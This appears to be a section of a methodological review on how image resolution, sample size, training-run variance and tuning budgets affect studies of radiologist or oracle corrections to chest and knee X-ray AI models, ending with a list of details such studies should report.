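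A system's stated input size can be misleading. One system's image network takes 518 by 518 pixels, but it received 224-pixel films that software had enlarged to fit, which added pixels but no detail.

| Experiment | Image the model read | Source of the human answers or corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 320 × 320, as published for CheXpert | Radiologists with high-resolution films and zoom |
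| Lotfinia and colleagues | 224 × 224 | Radiologists with 512 × 512 films, reading separately |
| Laguna and colleagues | 224 × 224 | Dataset labels, used as oracle corrections |
| Rafferty and colleagues | 299 × 299 | No corrections |
| Knee X-ray models with oracle corrections | 512 × 512 | Dataset labels, used as oracle corrections |

### What oracle corrections put back

Oracle corrections on small chest films resemble the most favourable combination in the invented example, where a small-image model is paired with a radiologist who has the originals. Laguna and colleagues cropped films to a square and shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels. Their corrections came from labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and those radiologists had worked from the original examinations. A correction could therefore restore information about a lung lesion that was no longer visible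 in the network's copy.

Some of the measured benefit may thus come from undoing the damage done by shrinking the images. Repeating the experiment at 512 pixels would show how much. The comparison between the models is fairer, since all had the same small images and labels. Image size doesn't easily explain why only the specially tuned network clearly benefited more from corrections than the others.

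Testing corrections on XpertCausal, the chest model of Rafferty and colleagues, would run into the same difficulty. Its input images are 299 by 299 pixels, so on a film 43 cm wide, each pixel covers 1.4 mm and a 5 mm nodule occupies about nine pixels. Its labels also come from written reports.

The researchers trained the model on a single graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, 16 films at a time. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had a card with eight times as much memory and could still fit only 16 films, but at 1,024 pixels. A 6-gigabyte card might hold two films of that size, which would make training very slow. Memory may not have been the only reason the researchers used 299-pixel images, since that is also the usual input size of the network they started from.

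XpertCausal's scores aren't clear evidence of lost detail. Its AUC was 0.87 for an enlarged heart, as expected for a large structure, and 0.76 for absent lung markings, a sign of pneumothorax. But it was 0.81 for nodular disease and only 0.72 for consolidation, which usually covers a larger area than a nodule. Rafferty and colleagues note that rarer findings tended to score lower. Separating the effect of rarity from that of resolution would require training at two image sizes.

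None of these experiments measured the benefit of corrections at different image sizes. The claim that small images distort the value of correction is an inference from two separate results. Networks miss more small findings on shrunken films, and radiologists miss more nodules on at least one kind of coarse image.

### Corrected labels that a network can't use

Shrinking images can also cancel the benefit of corrections used to retrain a network. Suppose 50 of 1,000 original training films show a small nodule, but after shrinking, no nodule is visible and all 1,000 films look alike. The dataset's labels mention 20 of the nodules, and a radiologist reviewing the originals adds the other 30.

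After the radiologist's correction, the network learns to give such films a 5% chance of a nodule instead of 2%. That is closer to how common these nodules really are, but the probability rises for all 1,000 films alike. The network still can't rank a film with a nodule above one without, so its AUC within this group stays at 0.5.

A large network might also memorise the 30 films, or link the new labels to an accidental feature the films share, such as a mark left by one X-ray machine. It would then do well on the training films but no better than before, or even worse, on new patients. A team that saw this might conclude that expert labels aren't worth the expense, when a network given larger images could have learned from all 30.

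Many findings stay visible at 224 pixels, and correcting their labels helps at any image size. The loss of benefit is greatest for small nodules, where a radiologist's careful second look probably adds the most labels.

Retraining only part of a network also limits the benefit. Laguna and colleagues tuned only the later layers of their networks, partly to simplify the computation and partly to keep the layers that process the image usable for other tasks. Thapa and colleagues didn't retrain the image network either. Such retraining can change a model's output for the patterns it already detects, but it can't make the model detect a nodule it previously missed. So neither experiment shows how much corrected labels could help if the whole network were retrained on them.

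### How many films a one-point gain takes

Even when the images are good enough, a study can be too small to detect the benefit. Suppose a radiologist overrides a model on 5% of films, rightly on 3% and wrongly on 2%. Accuracy rises by one percentage point. The number of films needed for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / g²,

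where D is the share of discordant cases and g is the gain in accuracy. With D = 0.05 and g = 0.01, n is about 3,900. A study of that size would have about 195 overrides, 117 of them right and 78 wrong.

If the gain were two points instead of one, the study would need only about 980 films. If the gain stayed at one point but the radiologist overrode the model on 10% of films, the study would need about 7,800, because the same net benefit would be subject to more chance variation.

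A study with 500 films would have about 25 overrides, perhaps 15 right and 10 wrong. It would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the gain, so about five out of six such studies would report no significant difference, and some readers would conclude that correction doesn't help. A difference would have to reach almost two points to be significant, so the studies that did detect the gain would report it as about twice its true size.

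The figure of 3,900 is for accuracy over all films. To detect a one-point gain in sensitivity, with the same share of overrides, researchers need 3,900 films that show the disease. If 5% of films show a nodule, they would have to collect 78,000 films. This is why many researchers use test sets with a higher share of diseased cases than radiologists see at work, although radiologists may then behave differently.

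Reading time is expensive too. Agarwal and colleagues paid $7.50 to $13 per reading to the companies that employed most of their radiologists. At those rates, reading 3,900 films once would cost about $29,000 to $51,000, and reading each film both with and without the model would cost twice as much.

More films don't make up for too few radiologists. If only two people read all 3,900 films, the result may be precise for those two but a poor guide to how others would perform. Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing a separate group for each condition would be impractical unless the effect were very large. They instead had each radiologist read under every condition. Their estimate was precise enough that a lack of data doesn't explain why they found no average benefit.

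### Too few training runs and settings

When a study tests a network, training adds another source of chance. The network starts from random values, so two runs on the same films give slightly different models. Laguna and colleagues trained each of their chest models ten times. Across those runs, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.006 for the ordinary network and 0.007 for the one tuned to respond to corrections.

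With only one training run per model, the difference between the two scores would have varied by about 0.009 by chance. A true gain of 0.01, about what adult chest films typically gain from going from 224 to 512 pixels, would have looked like a loss about one time in seven. Averaging over ten runs of each model reduces the variation to about 0.003, which makes a gain of 0.01 fairly easy to see.

Larger images and repeated training runs both require more computing time. One of these chest models took up to 10 hours to train at 224 pixels. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, one run at 1,024 could take nearly nine days, and ten runs could occupy one graphics card for almost three months. A team with a single card may have to either shrink its images, which blurs them, or do too few runs to be confident in the result.

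Rafferty and colleagues report one AUC for each model. XpertCausal reached 0.797, and a version that had to learn on its own which diseases produce which findings reached 0.763. If scores vary between training runs about as much as they did for Laguna and colleagues, the gap is too large to be explained by that variation.

The ordinary network's AUC of 0.683 in the same comparison is harder to interpret. A network of the same design, trained on the same films, averaged 0.80 for the individual findings, some of which are close to the diagnosis itself. More tuning might have narrowed the ordinary network's gap a little. A small budget can exaggerate the benefit of a new method as well as hide it, if researchers put most of their effort into the method and little into its competitor.

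Few research teams can try every setting. For their main chest results, Laguna and colleagues used one fixed value for how strongly a correction changes the network's internal activity, read the findings with a simple linear formula, and chose at random which findings to correct. On photographs of animals, they also tried stronger changes, a more flexible formula, and correcting the most uncertain findings first. Each of these alternatives made corrections more effective. The ordinary chest network that didn't respond to corrections might have responded with other settings.

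A small computing budget can also rule out a comparison. Laguna and colleagues left the standard concept bottleneck model out of their tests on everyday photographs with Stable Diffusion, a large image-generating network, because they lacked the computing power to retrain a network that big.

### What a study should report

A study of correction would be much easier to interpret if it gave the following details:

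- the smallest size that each image had at any stage, the file format, and the version that the radiologist saw, including whether she could enlarge it;
- the results by width of the finding in millimetres, so that a gain on small nodules doesn't disappear in an average;
- the model's own score at a larger image size, or at least on a sample of films;
- the numbers of right and wrong overrides, with a confidence interval for the difference and the sample-size calculation that the researchers made beforehand;
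- the number of training runs, the variation between them, and the settings that the team tried for each model, including the ones it was meant to beat.

The confidence interval matters most when a study finds no benefit. With 500 films and 5% discordant cases, it would extend about two percentage points in either direction, so a study that found no difference could still have missed a useful gain. With 3,900 films, it would extend about 0.7 points.

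A team that lacks the computing power to train a network on larger images can check whether image size is the problem. It can shrink the films on which the model missed a nodule to the model's input size, mix them with normal films, and ask a radiologist to read them. If she finds the nodule on the small copy, the model had enough detail to find it too, and better training may help more than larger images. If she doesn't, shrinking the film may have removed the detail needed to find the nodule, although a network can sometimes use patterns that people can't see. This check would also show which corrected labels are likely to be worth using for retraining at that size.
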